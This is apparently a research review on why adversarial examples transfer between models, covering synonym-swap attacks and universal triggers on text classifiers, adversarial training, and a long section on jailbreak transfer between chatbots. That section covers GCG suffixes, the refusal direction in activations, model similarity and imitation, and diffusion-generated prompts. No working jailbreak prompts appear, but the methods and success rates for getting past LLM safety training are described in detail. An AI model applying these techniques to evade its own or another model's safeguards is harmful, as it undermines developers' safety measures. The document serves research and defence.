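| Success rate | Rules from six models | Rules from counts | PWWS | GeneticAttack |
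|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, an LSTM | 75.9% | 45.1% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| AG News, a CNN | 75.1% | 39.7% | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| Film reviews, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |

On AG News, the rules from six models did as well as PWWS, and better against the LSTM. PWWS sent the target about 176 queries per text. GeneticAttack sent about 381 and did better than both.

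The six models that produced the rules come from the same pool of 63, which could inflate the average success rate, but not by much. Even if the rules had fooled those six every time, they would still average about 66% against the other 57. Yuan and colleagues also repeated the procedure on SNLI and tested the rules on three models outside the pool. The success rates were 68% to 74%, within about two points of TextFooler's.

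Counts alone reach 39.6%, which is 57% of the 69.0% that the models' rules reach. The data may explain more than 57% of the rules' success, because the models learned from the same data and can pick up associations that depend on several words at once, which single-word counts miss. The data may also explain less, because changing up to 30% of the words damages a text, and some stories would fool a classifier after random synonym swaps. Yuan and colleagues don't report a baseline for random swaps. Simple word-label links seem to account for a substantial part of the shared weakness on AG News, but a model's outputs also seem to contain much useful information that the counts don't.

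The gap is much smaller on film reviews, at 79.0% against 87.7%. This may be because single words matter more in a short review, but some of the swaps also change the review's real sentiment. One rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, and a reader might well agree with a classifier that then finds the review less positive.

Word swaps on AG News also change the meaning. One turns the company name "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web", which keeps the story's topic but would fail a strict check that the meaning is unchanged.

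### Attacking several models at once

An attack on a single model can exploit quirks that no other model has. If the attacker instead targets the average output of several models, a swap that fools only one of them barely changes that average. The search therefore tends to find swaps that affect most of the models, and these are more likely to affect a new model too.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied systems that answer questions about a passage. They searched for words that, when placed before any passage, make the system give an answer of the attacker's choice. For "who" questions, a phrase made against one model worked 48.3% of the time on that model and 15.4% on a model that reads characters. When they made the phrase against the original model and a second one that differed only in its random starting values,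 success fell to 34.4% on the original model but rose to 33.5% on the character-based model.

Deleting words from a phrase had a similar effect. It always lowered success on the source model, but for "where" questions the best deletions raised success on another model from 30.7% to 51.3%. Randomly resizing the picture at each step likewise helps image attacks transfer between models. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a way to keep the attack from overfitting to its source model.

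Yuan and colleagues needed to choose a few models that would cover the whole pool. For a candidate set $S$, a pool of targets $T$ and a set of attacks $A$, they maximised

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\;\max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t}\;\min_{a \in A}\; r(s,t,a)$$

where $r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from $s$ to $t$ under attack $a$. For each target, the formula takes the member of $S$ whose examples transfer best, judged by its worst attack, and then averages over the targets.

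This favours models with different strengths. Suppose one attack is tested on two targets. Source 1 transfers to them at 50% and 20%, source 2 at 45% and 25%, and source 3 at 20% and 45%. Source 3 has the lowest average, but it is the best partner for source 1, since together they score (50 + 45)/2 = 47.5%, while sources 1 and 2 score only 37.5%. The formula uses each member's transfer rates separately, so it only approximates how well an attack on the members' averaged outputs will transfer.

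The 63 models had too many possible combinations to test, so Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly merges good sets and replaces a member at random. One six-model set it chose for AG News combined LSTMs, CNNs and RoBERTa, with several kinds of tokenization and embeddings. The algorithm's sets usually beat those a senior researcher picked, especially when the sets were small. Examples made with some sets even transferred better than examples made with a second copy of the target usually do, because the copy has its own quirks.

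Beyond six models, each addition to the ensemble raised the average transfer rate by less. The largest ensembles the paper lists have seven models, so it is hard to say how much more a far larger one would gain.

### Universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues also attacked classifiers with universal triggers, words that push a model towards one label whatever text follows. Their search starts from a filler word such as "the" and repeatedly swaps in more effective ones, using a HotFlip-style gradient estimate averaged over a batch of texts. In an attack on film review classification, the search wasn't allowed to use sentiment words, yet placing "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

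On SNLI, a single word is enough. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on two models and held back a third, which used ELMo, a set of pretrained embeddings that take context into account. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where that sentence follows from the first:

| | ESIM (source) | Decomposable Attention (source) | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (held back) |
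|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

The triggers are largely words associated with a label in the dataset. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's second sentences, and they tended to use the same words whenever they needed a contradiction. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with "contradicts" in the dataset, and "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens" are all above the 99th percentile. Choosing words by PMI alone also works. Adding "tv" cut one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to 1.45%, and adding "naked" cut it to 3.77%.

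Not every trigger fits this pattern. For example, "conspicuous", a trigger for "follows", is only at the 22nd percentile. Some triggers may also change the right answer, since a sentence that begins with "nobody" could reasonably count as a contradiction. "Tv" is better evidence, because it is hard to see how that word could contradict anything.

Triggers were much less effective on pairs that already contradicted each other, lowering accuracy by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect the models treat words shared by both sentences as a sign that one follows from the other. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap, so it can't take advantage of this.

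Simple counts from the data explain the triggers well for SNLI, partly for AG News, and poorly for question answering. In question answering, some words in the successful phrases never occurred near answers to the relevant type of question, and phrases built from high-PMI words did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's answer alone.

### Shared units and similar representations

The models compared in these text experiments were trained on the same dataset, so shared data can't explain why examples transfer better between some pairs of models than others. When Yuan and colleagues tested different factors, they found that tokenization mattered most for transfer.

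In one of their examples, they replaced "Storage" in a headline that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings" with each of eight synonyms, and measured how far each swap lowered the log-probability of the correct label. In each of the 12 single-layer word-based models, "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing" had exactly the same effect, probably because none of them was in the models' vocabulary and each became the same "unknown word" token. In the character-based models, the effects differed from word to word. Word-based models may therefore seem to misunderstand rare synonyms in the same way partly because their vocabularies lack the same words.

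Transfer also depends on how the classifiers represent words. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues trained three architectures on frozen pretrained embeddings and tested how well triggers transferred between them. They divided each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. On Yelp reviews, triggers made for an LSTM with fastText embeddings scored 0.80 on a CNN with the same embeddings but 0 on a CNN with GloVe embeddings, even though both CNNs were trained on the same reviews for the same task.

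The pattern didn't hold on short film reviews, where the same LSTM's triggers scored 0.70 or more on all the GloVe models. Li and colleagues conclude that embeddings matter more than architecture, while Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different kinds of attack, and freezing the embeddings probably made them matter more.

Image researchers have a more exact account of similar representations. Suppose an attacker takes a small step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that most raises the source model's loss $L_s$. The target's loss $L_t$ then rises by about

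$$\epsilon\, \lVert \nabla L_t \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the step hurts both models, and if they are at right angles it does nothing to the target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that transfer also depends on smoothness, meaning how slowly the source's gradient changes as the input moves.

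Comparing gradients doesn't carry over directly to text. Two image classifiers receive the same pixels, but two text classifiers usually turn a word such as "brilliant" into different vectors, so their gradients aren't comparable. A closer equivalent would be to check whether the two models rank the possible word swaps in the same order.

The explanation is also incomplete for images. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows two networks that both recognise a snake, one mainly from its belly and the other from its head and tail. An attack that disturbs only the belly could easily fail on the second network.

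### Separating the explanations

The evidence suggests that examples transfer between small text classifiers mainly because the classifiers learn the same associations between words and labels. Swaps chosen using only word-label counts fool many models, and on SNLI a single word chosen this way is enough. But tokenization and representations affect which associations a model learns, and therefore which other models share its mistakes.

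A stronger test would vary the training data while holding the models fixed. One could split a dataset into two halves that share no texts, train the same model on each, and compare transfer between them with transfer between two copies trained on the same half. Accidental links, such as those involving "toilet" and "bathroom", should differ between the halves, so transfer should fall if it depends on them. More stable links would appear in both halves. In AG News, for example, 220 of 238 occurrences of "Spitzer" are in business stories, so removing that link would require training the second model on news from another period or source. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sets out eight combinations of match and mismatch between attacker and target, and warns that hate-speech datasets differ so much that transfer between models trained on them isn't guaranteed.

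A recent image experiment is a good model for the full design. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked images, one for each combination of six networks, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then measured how much sharing each property raised the success of transferred examples while the other properties stayed fixed:

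| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Same training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |

The two columns show different attacks, and the factors rank differently under each. With AutoAttack, sharing training data hardly matters, while with CW-EOT it matters more than sharing the network. A text version of the experiment would therefore need several attacks to show which explanation matters most. It should also vary the tokenizer, and it should train each model more than once, which Mamede and colleagues didn't do.

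Repeating the relabelling experiment on text would test the fragile-features hypothesis directly. Researchers would alter positive reviews until a model classified them as negative, and human readers would remove every review whose sentiment had really changed. The researchers would then relabel the remaining reviews as negative, train a new classifier on them, and test it on ordinary reviews. The human check is needed because the negative labels on the removed reviews would be correct, so a classifier could learn from them even if fragile features didn't exist.

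## Transfer between large language models

Chatbots write free-form text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so research on transfer between large language models is mostly about whether a jailbreak made against one model also works on another. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

### What counts as success

The correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, whatever the attacker adds to it, so the attacker has no label to preserve. Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this makes an attack on a language model easier to define than an attack on a classifier.

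Some early evaluations counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if the answer was useless. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that weak judges often pass answers with no harmful content, which exaggerates transfer. Their judge scores how much an answer helps with the original harmful request. Using the original request matters most for attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, because the new prompt may ask for something harmless, and answering it is not a mistake.

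Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, ten attempts will produce at least one harmful answer 65% of the time. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per prompt.

### Other prompts and other models

A jailbreak made for one request can transfer, meaning that it also works on other requests to the same model or on other models. Much of the research uses suffixes, mostly meaningless strings that the GCG attack optimises and adds to the end of a request.

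Transfer across prompts can be very high. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that suffixes for some easily attacked models succeeded more often on 25 new requests than on the 25 used to make them. These suffixes also worked on requests about other subjects, such as hate speech, though all the requests were of similar length.

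### The 2023 result and later tests

Transfer across models is less dependable. Zou and colleagues made suffixes against two open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them with 388 new harmful requests on commercial models that are now long out of date. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
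| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row gives the attacker four tries at each request. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers per try, so the 66.0% figure allows up to 32 chances per request. They also saw signs of overfitting. As the search went on, transfer to other models rose and then fell, while the suffix kept improving on the models it was made for.

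Zou and colleagues suggested that the transfer rate to GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making it partly a copy of the target. They proposed testing this by making similar copies of other commercial models and checking whether transfer to those models improved.

Meade and colleagues repeated the attack with the same source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the request alone. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. These three had gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. OpenChat-3.5-7B had no preference training but still resisted some suffixes.

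A model can refuse plain harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, averaged over five benchmarks. But when they attacked it directly with GCG, success rates became high within the first few steps of the search.

Some suffixes transferred poorly because they barely worked on the model they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. This doesn't explain why suffixes optimised on Vicuna failed to transfer, since Vicuna was easy to attack directly.

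The two papers' findings are consistent. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used a stricter test, with a safety classifier as the judge and a more varied set of requests (25 in the original set contained the word "bomb"). The results show that optimised suffixes can transfer to some models, but that an attacker can't rely on this transfer.

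### The refusal direction

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines models' activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer, to find what successful suffixes have in common. It builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that subtracting one particular vector from the activations makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

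This vector, the refusal direction, is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the last token:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Write $\mathbf{a}_i$ for the activations on prompt $i$ alone and $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ for those on the same prompt with suffix $j$. Ball and colleagues measured four features:

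- Refusal connectivity, $\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}$, is how strongly the prompt alone points in the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, $\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}_{ij} \cdot \mathbf{v}$, is how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves them at right angles to the refusal direction.
- Semantic similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the new prompt and the prompt the suffix was made for.

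As a two-dimensional example, let $\mathbf{v}$ be $(1, 0)$. If a suffix moves a prompt's activations from $(5, 1)$ to $(2, 5)$, the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

Ball and colleagues used 100 harmful questions and four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they made 100 adversarial suffixes per question and tried each suffix on the other 99 questions, which gives 990,000 suffix-question pairs. A language model judged the answers, and a human checker agreed with its judgments on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

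Some questions were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many questions. A few suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others.

Ball and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict which pairs would succeed, first from each feature alone and then from the three activation features together. They accounted for some prompts and suffixes being more successful than others. In the table, a coefficient of $b$ means that raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^b$. In the joint analysis, this holds when the other features are at their averages.

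| Feature | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
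| Semantic similarity, alone | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Suffix push is the best predictor of success in most cases. For Qwen, its coefficient of 2.59 means that a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of success by about 13, enough to raise a 3% chance to 29%. Semantic similarity explains less than 5% of the variation for any model, so a suffix made for a question about fraud is only slightly more likely to work on another question about fraud than on an unrelated one.

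Refusal connectivity matters more in the joint analysis because, by definition, the activations' final position along the refusal direction is their starting position minus the push. If two prompts receive the same push, the one that started further along ends further along, and the model is more likely to refuse it.

The three activation features and their interactions explain 69% of the variation for Qwen but only 19% for Llama 3.2. These features also describe a late step in the process. A successful jailbreak moves the activations away from refusal almost by definition, so the result does not explain why a given string of tokens has this effect, or why it has the same effect in a second model.

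There is much less evidence on transfer between models. Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficients were 1.34 for suffix push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift, which is much the same pattern as within Qwen. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that none of the coefficients was significant.

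To test whether changing these features changes the outcome, Ball and colleagues also rephrased each question ten ways. Wordings closer to the refusal direction were slightly harder to jailbreak. The correlation was −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so closeness to the refusal direction accounts for at most about 3% of the variation.

They then changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, while two others lowered it to about 1%. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% at best, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 pairs.

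These gains may not reflect better transfer. The suffix-push test paired each of 2,000 suffixes with each of 20 questions, and 2,000 of the resulting 40,000 pairs matched a suffix with the question it was made for. Successes rose from 552 to 855, so improvement on those 2,000 pairs alone could account for the whole increase.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues studied transfer between models on a larger scale, with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and had each model answer each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by the average score of its ten answers, and counted it as successful on the target model if the best answer from that model scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

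They measured how similar two models are using 10,000 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, and then calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

A similarity of 0.5 means the two models share about 67 of the 100 neighbours on average. Few pairs of models scored higher.

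A jailbreak's strength on the source model better predicted its success on the target model when the two models were more similar. The prediction was never weak for very similar models, and it was strong for some dissimilar pairs too. The relationship between similarity and predictive strength was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Predictive strength measures whether jailbreaks rank in the same order on both models, so it can be high even if few of them work on the target.

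Angell and colleagues then ran something close to the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed. They trained a source model to imitate a target from another family, using only the target's answers to harmless instructions. In one case, this raised the similarity between a Gemma and a Qwen model from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Jailbreaks made on the imitator transferred better to the target in all three pairs tested. This is better evidence than a correlation that similarity causes transfer, but imitation also changes a model's style and wording, and either change could help a jailbreak transfer.

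Similarity matters even more if the attacker changes the embeddings directly. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that give identical outputs for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. A change $\delta$ to the first network's internal representation changes its output by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the vector that turns the representation into an output. The same change in the second network can have a different effect, $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the matrix relating the two representations.

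If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the second effect averages zero, and its typical size relative to the first is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on eight language models. Optimised embeddings that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on others, except where the models' representations were closely aligned.

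Defenders can use transfer too. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) send each prompt to small models first and have a safety classifier check their answers before the main model sees the prompt. Transfer rates from large models to small ones varied, but jailbreaks and harmless prompts still produced different shares of unsafe answers. Compared with checking the prompt alone, the method reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, with a standard deviation about as large. Some of this may not strictly be transfer, because one of the small models, OPT-125M, had no safety training and might answer the harmful request without any jailbreak.

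### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain transfer by how likely a prompt is in natural language. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ among natural prompts that lead to harmful text, and $\tilde p_1(x)$ and $\tilde p_2(x)$ the corresponding probabilities for two models. A data-specific prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$. Because language models learn from much of the same text, they should respond to it in similar ways:

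$$\tilde q(x) \approx \tilde p_1(x) \approx \tilde p_2(x)$$

A harmful request reworded in the past tense is an example. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to lead to harmful text in natural language but works on one particular model:

$$\tilde q(x) < \tilde p_1(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde p_1(x) \gg \tilde p_2(x)$$

Hu and colleagues put GCG suffixes in this group, along with Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes, such as scrambled words and unusual capitalization, until one works.

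To produce data-specific prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which learns how likely prompts and answers are to occur together and can therefore suggest a prompt for a given answer. They generated prompts against Llama3-8B using the diffusion model, GCG and Best-of-N, then tested them on Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B, Zephyr-7B and two versions of Llama3-8B hardened against jailbreaks. The diffusion prompts transferred substantially better than those from the other two methods. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't list the rates.

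The hardened targets make this comparison less informative. Even when Hu and colleagues attacked those two models directly, GCG succeeded on only 9% and 3% of requests, while diffusion prompts succeeded on 94% and 92%. GCG suffixes from another model would therefore be expected to fail on these targets even if the suffixes were not specific to their source model.

GCG was also the weakest of the three attacks on the source model, where it succeeded on 39% of requests, compared with 98% for diffusion prompts and 99% for Best-of-N. If the transfer rates cover all requests, GCG had fewer working prompts to transfer. Comparing diffusion prompts with Best-of-N is fairer in this respect, because the two succeeded about equally often on the source model.

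The variety of an attack's prompts may also affect how often it succeeds. Hu and colleagues generally count an attack as successful if any of its candidate prompts works, and their main evaluation used 1,024 diffusion prompts. If each prompt independently had a 0.5% chance of working, at least one would work 99% of the time. The diffusion prompts were much more varied than those from the other two attacks, so their successes were probably closer to independent.

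Hu and colleagues take the high transfer as confirmation that the diffusion prompts are data-specific. This argument is partly circular, because the distinction is also meant to explain transfer. Measuring each prompt's likelihood separately and checking whether it predicts transfer would avoid the circularity.

### Whether fluent prompts transfer better

There is some evidence that fluent adversarial prompts transfer better between models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that prompts generated with diffusion models have low perplexity, and in Hu and colleagues' comparison they transferred better than garbled text and optimised strings. But the diffusion prompts differed from the others in meaning and variety as well as fluency, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

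Unreadable strings can also transfer very well. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on GPT-3.5, and Gupta and colleagues found even higher success rates among 16 models that handle both images and text. They made GCG suffixes on two of the models at a time and tested them on the other 14 with text alone. Success ranged from 0% to 100% for a single attack, and tended to be higher on models built on the same language model as those used to make the suffixes.

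A string that looks meaningless to people may also be meaningful to a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that optimised strings lie close, in a model's embedding space, to the harmful text they are meant to produce and to other text with a similar meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed readable fragments of relevant instructions in some of their suffixes, more often in those optimised on several prompts and models. Perplexity could therefore be a poor guide to transfer, because a string can be very unlikely as English and still have a meaning that several models recognise.

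## Adversarial training with substituted words

Developers can use a successful attack to train the model. They alter training texts until the model gets them wrong, then train it on both the altered texts, with their original labels, and the unaltered ones. With word substitutions, the benefit depends on how close the substitutions come to the most damaging ones an attacker could make, and on whether the original labels are still correct.

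### The objective

Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training text, $y$ is its label, and $B(x)$ is the set of allowed altered texts, such as every text made by replacing words in $x$ with listed synonyms. The loss $L$ is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The inner maximum finds the altered text with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the training data $D$, and the outer minimum adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the average as small as possible.

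Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a positive review, and 0.90 and 0.40 for two altered versions. The losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.92. Ordinary training uses only the original review, whose small loss barely changes the model, while adversarial training trains on the altered version with the highest loss.

The formula uses the same $y$ for every text in $B(x)$, so it assumes that no allowed alteration changes the correct label.

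The maximum is also too hard to compute exactly. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight substitutes per word and still counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions of an IMDB review. Training methods differ mainly in what they use instead:

| What replaces the maximum | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The loss on the worst text that an attack finds | The model trains on real texts | A better attack may find a worse text |
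| The loss at the worst point found in a region of embeddings | The region covers every combination of synonyms | Most points in it match no text |
| A number that the loss cannot exceed | The result is a guarantee | The number may be far above the true maximum |

### One batch or fresh examples

The simplest version of adversarial training generates only one batch of adversarial examples. Researchers train a model normally, attack it on its own training texts, add the examples that fool it to the training data, and train a new model on the enlarged set.

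The online version alternates between training the model and attacking its current version to generate new training examples. This follows the objective more closely than training on a fixed batch, because the worst alteration depends on the weights. Once the weights change, the examples in a fixed batch are attacks on an older model, and only those that transfer to the new one still have a high loss. The new model can learn to handle the swaps in that batch while remaining vulnerable to others.

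Online training takes a lot of computation. At TextFooler's 1,134 queries per review, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take about 28 million queries. Ordinary training processes each review once per epoch (a full pass through the training data). Jia and colleagues decided against adversarial training in 2019 because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. They note that Ebrahimi and colleagues had tried adversarial training with a fast character-editing attack, but that a slower search still fooled the resulting models.

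Memory is another obstacle. Image researchers generate new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, the small group of inputs used for each weight update. Doing the same for text is harder because text attacks often need additional neural networks to check meaning or suggest words, and these must share the processor's memory with the model being trained. The Universal Sentence Encoder alone can take up 9 gigabytes.

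### The first trials

Jin and colleagues tried the one-batch version when they introduced TextFooler. They attacked BERT on its training texts, added the examples that fooled it to the training set, retrained BERT, and ran TextFooler again on the new model.

| | Short film reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any attack | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| After-attack accuracy, normal training | 11.5% | 4.0% |
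| After-attack accuracy, adversarial training | 18.7% | 8.3% |
| Words changed, normal training | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Words changed, adversarial training | 21.0% | 20.1% |

These gains are small. The attack had lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by 74.5 percentage points, and training recovered 7.2 of them, about a tenth. On SNLI, it recovered 4.3 of 85.4 points, about a twentieth. If clean accuracy stayed roughly the same, TextFooler still succeeded on about 78% of the reviews and 91% of the sentence pairs that the retrained models classified correctly. This was also an easy test, since the researchers trained and tested with the same attack.

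The film-review gain may not be reliable. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs per dataset and found no significant change in robustness. The results varied a lot between runs, and even between epochs of the same run. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and happened to see an improvement. With about 1,000 test reviews, a difference of 7.2 points is too large to be sampling error, but it could still be due to chance, because two models trained on identical data can differ.

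Morris and colleagues tested whether better adversarial examples make better training data. They attacked the 9,595 film reviews in the training set with TextFooler and with TFAdjusted, their version with stricter filters. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to the original reviews, trained BERT for ten epochs, and averaged the results over five runs. TextFooler's examples lowered clean accuracy, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly, though Morris and colleagues describe neither effect as strong. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust to either attack.

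The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because TextFooler also contributed nine times as many examples. Adding only 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have shown how much of the damage came from their quality and how much from their number.

### How changed labels do harm

One positive review in this dataset praises a cast's "beautifully articulated portrayals". TextFooler changed this to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT then classified the review as negative with 60.3% confidence. Many readers would also read the changed review as negative. But adversarial training keeps the label "positive", so it trains the model to treat "terribly jointed" as praise.

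The share of wrong labels in the training set can become substantial. If 8% of TextFooler's 7,382 examples had changed sentiment, the upper estimate from Jin and colleagues' human judges, about 590 of the 16,977 texts in the enlarged training set would have wrong labels, or 3.5%. At the 21% that Xu and colleagues' readers saw as reversed, the share would be about 9%. With TFAdjusted, an error rate of 8% would produce only 66 wrong labels, or 0.6%.

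These wrong labels also have more influence than most correct ones. With the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the training label, the gradient on the model's score for that label is proportional to $1 - p$. BERT gave the original review a 99.9% chance of being positive, so $1 - p$ was about 0.001. It gave the altered version 39.7%, which raises $1 - p$ to about 0.6 and makes the gradient hundreds of times as large. A valid adversarial example has just as large an effect, and the objective doesn't distinguish it from a mislabeled one.

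A model trained this way can also seem more robust than it is. If it learns to ignore "terribly", it will still label a review "positive" when an attacker inserts the word. Its after-attack accuracy will go up, even though it has become worse at identifying the sentiment of reviews.

### A2T

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made online training affordable with a cheaper attack called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". It works like TextFooler, but ranks the words by the gradient of the loss instead of deleting each one in turn:

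$$I(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \big\rVert_1$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of word $x_i$. The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means adding up the absolute values of the gradient's components. If the gradient for "superb" were $(0.4, -0.3)$, its importance would be 0.7. One forward and one backward pass through the model score every word in the text, however long it is.

A2T also checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the Universal Sentence Encoder's memory. It looks up each word's neighbours in advance. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Switching to the gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds. At those speeds, one pass over Yoo and Qi's 20,000 training reviews would take four days with TextFooler and 33 hours with A2T.

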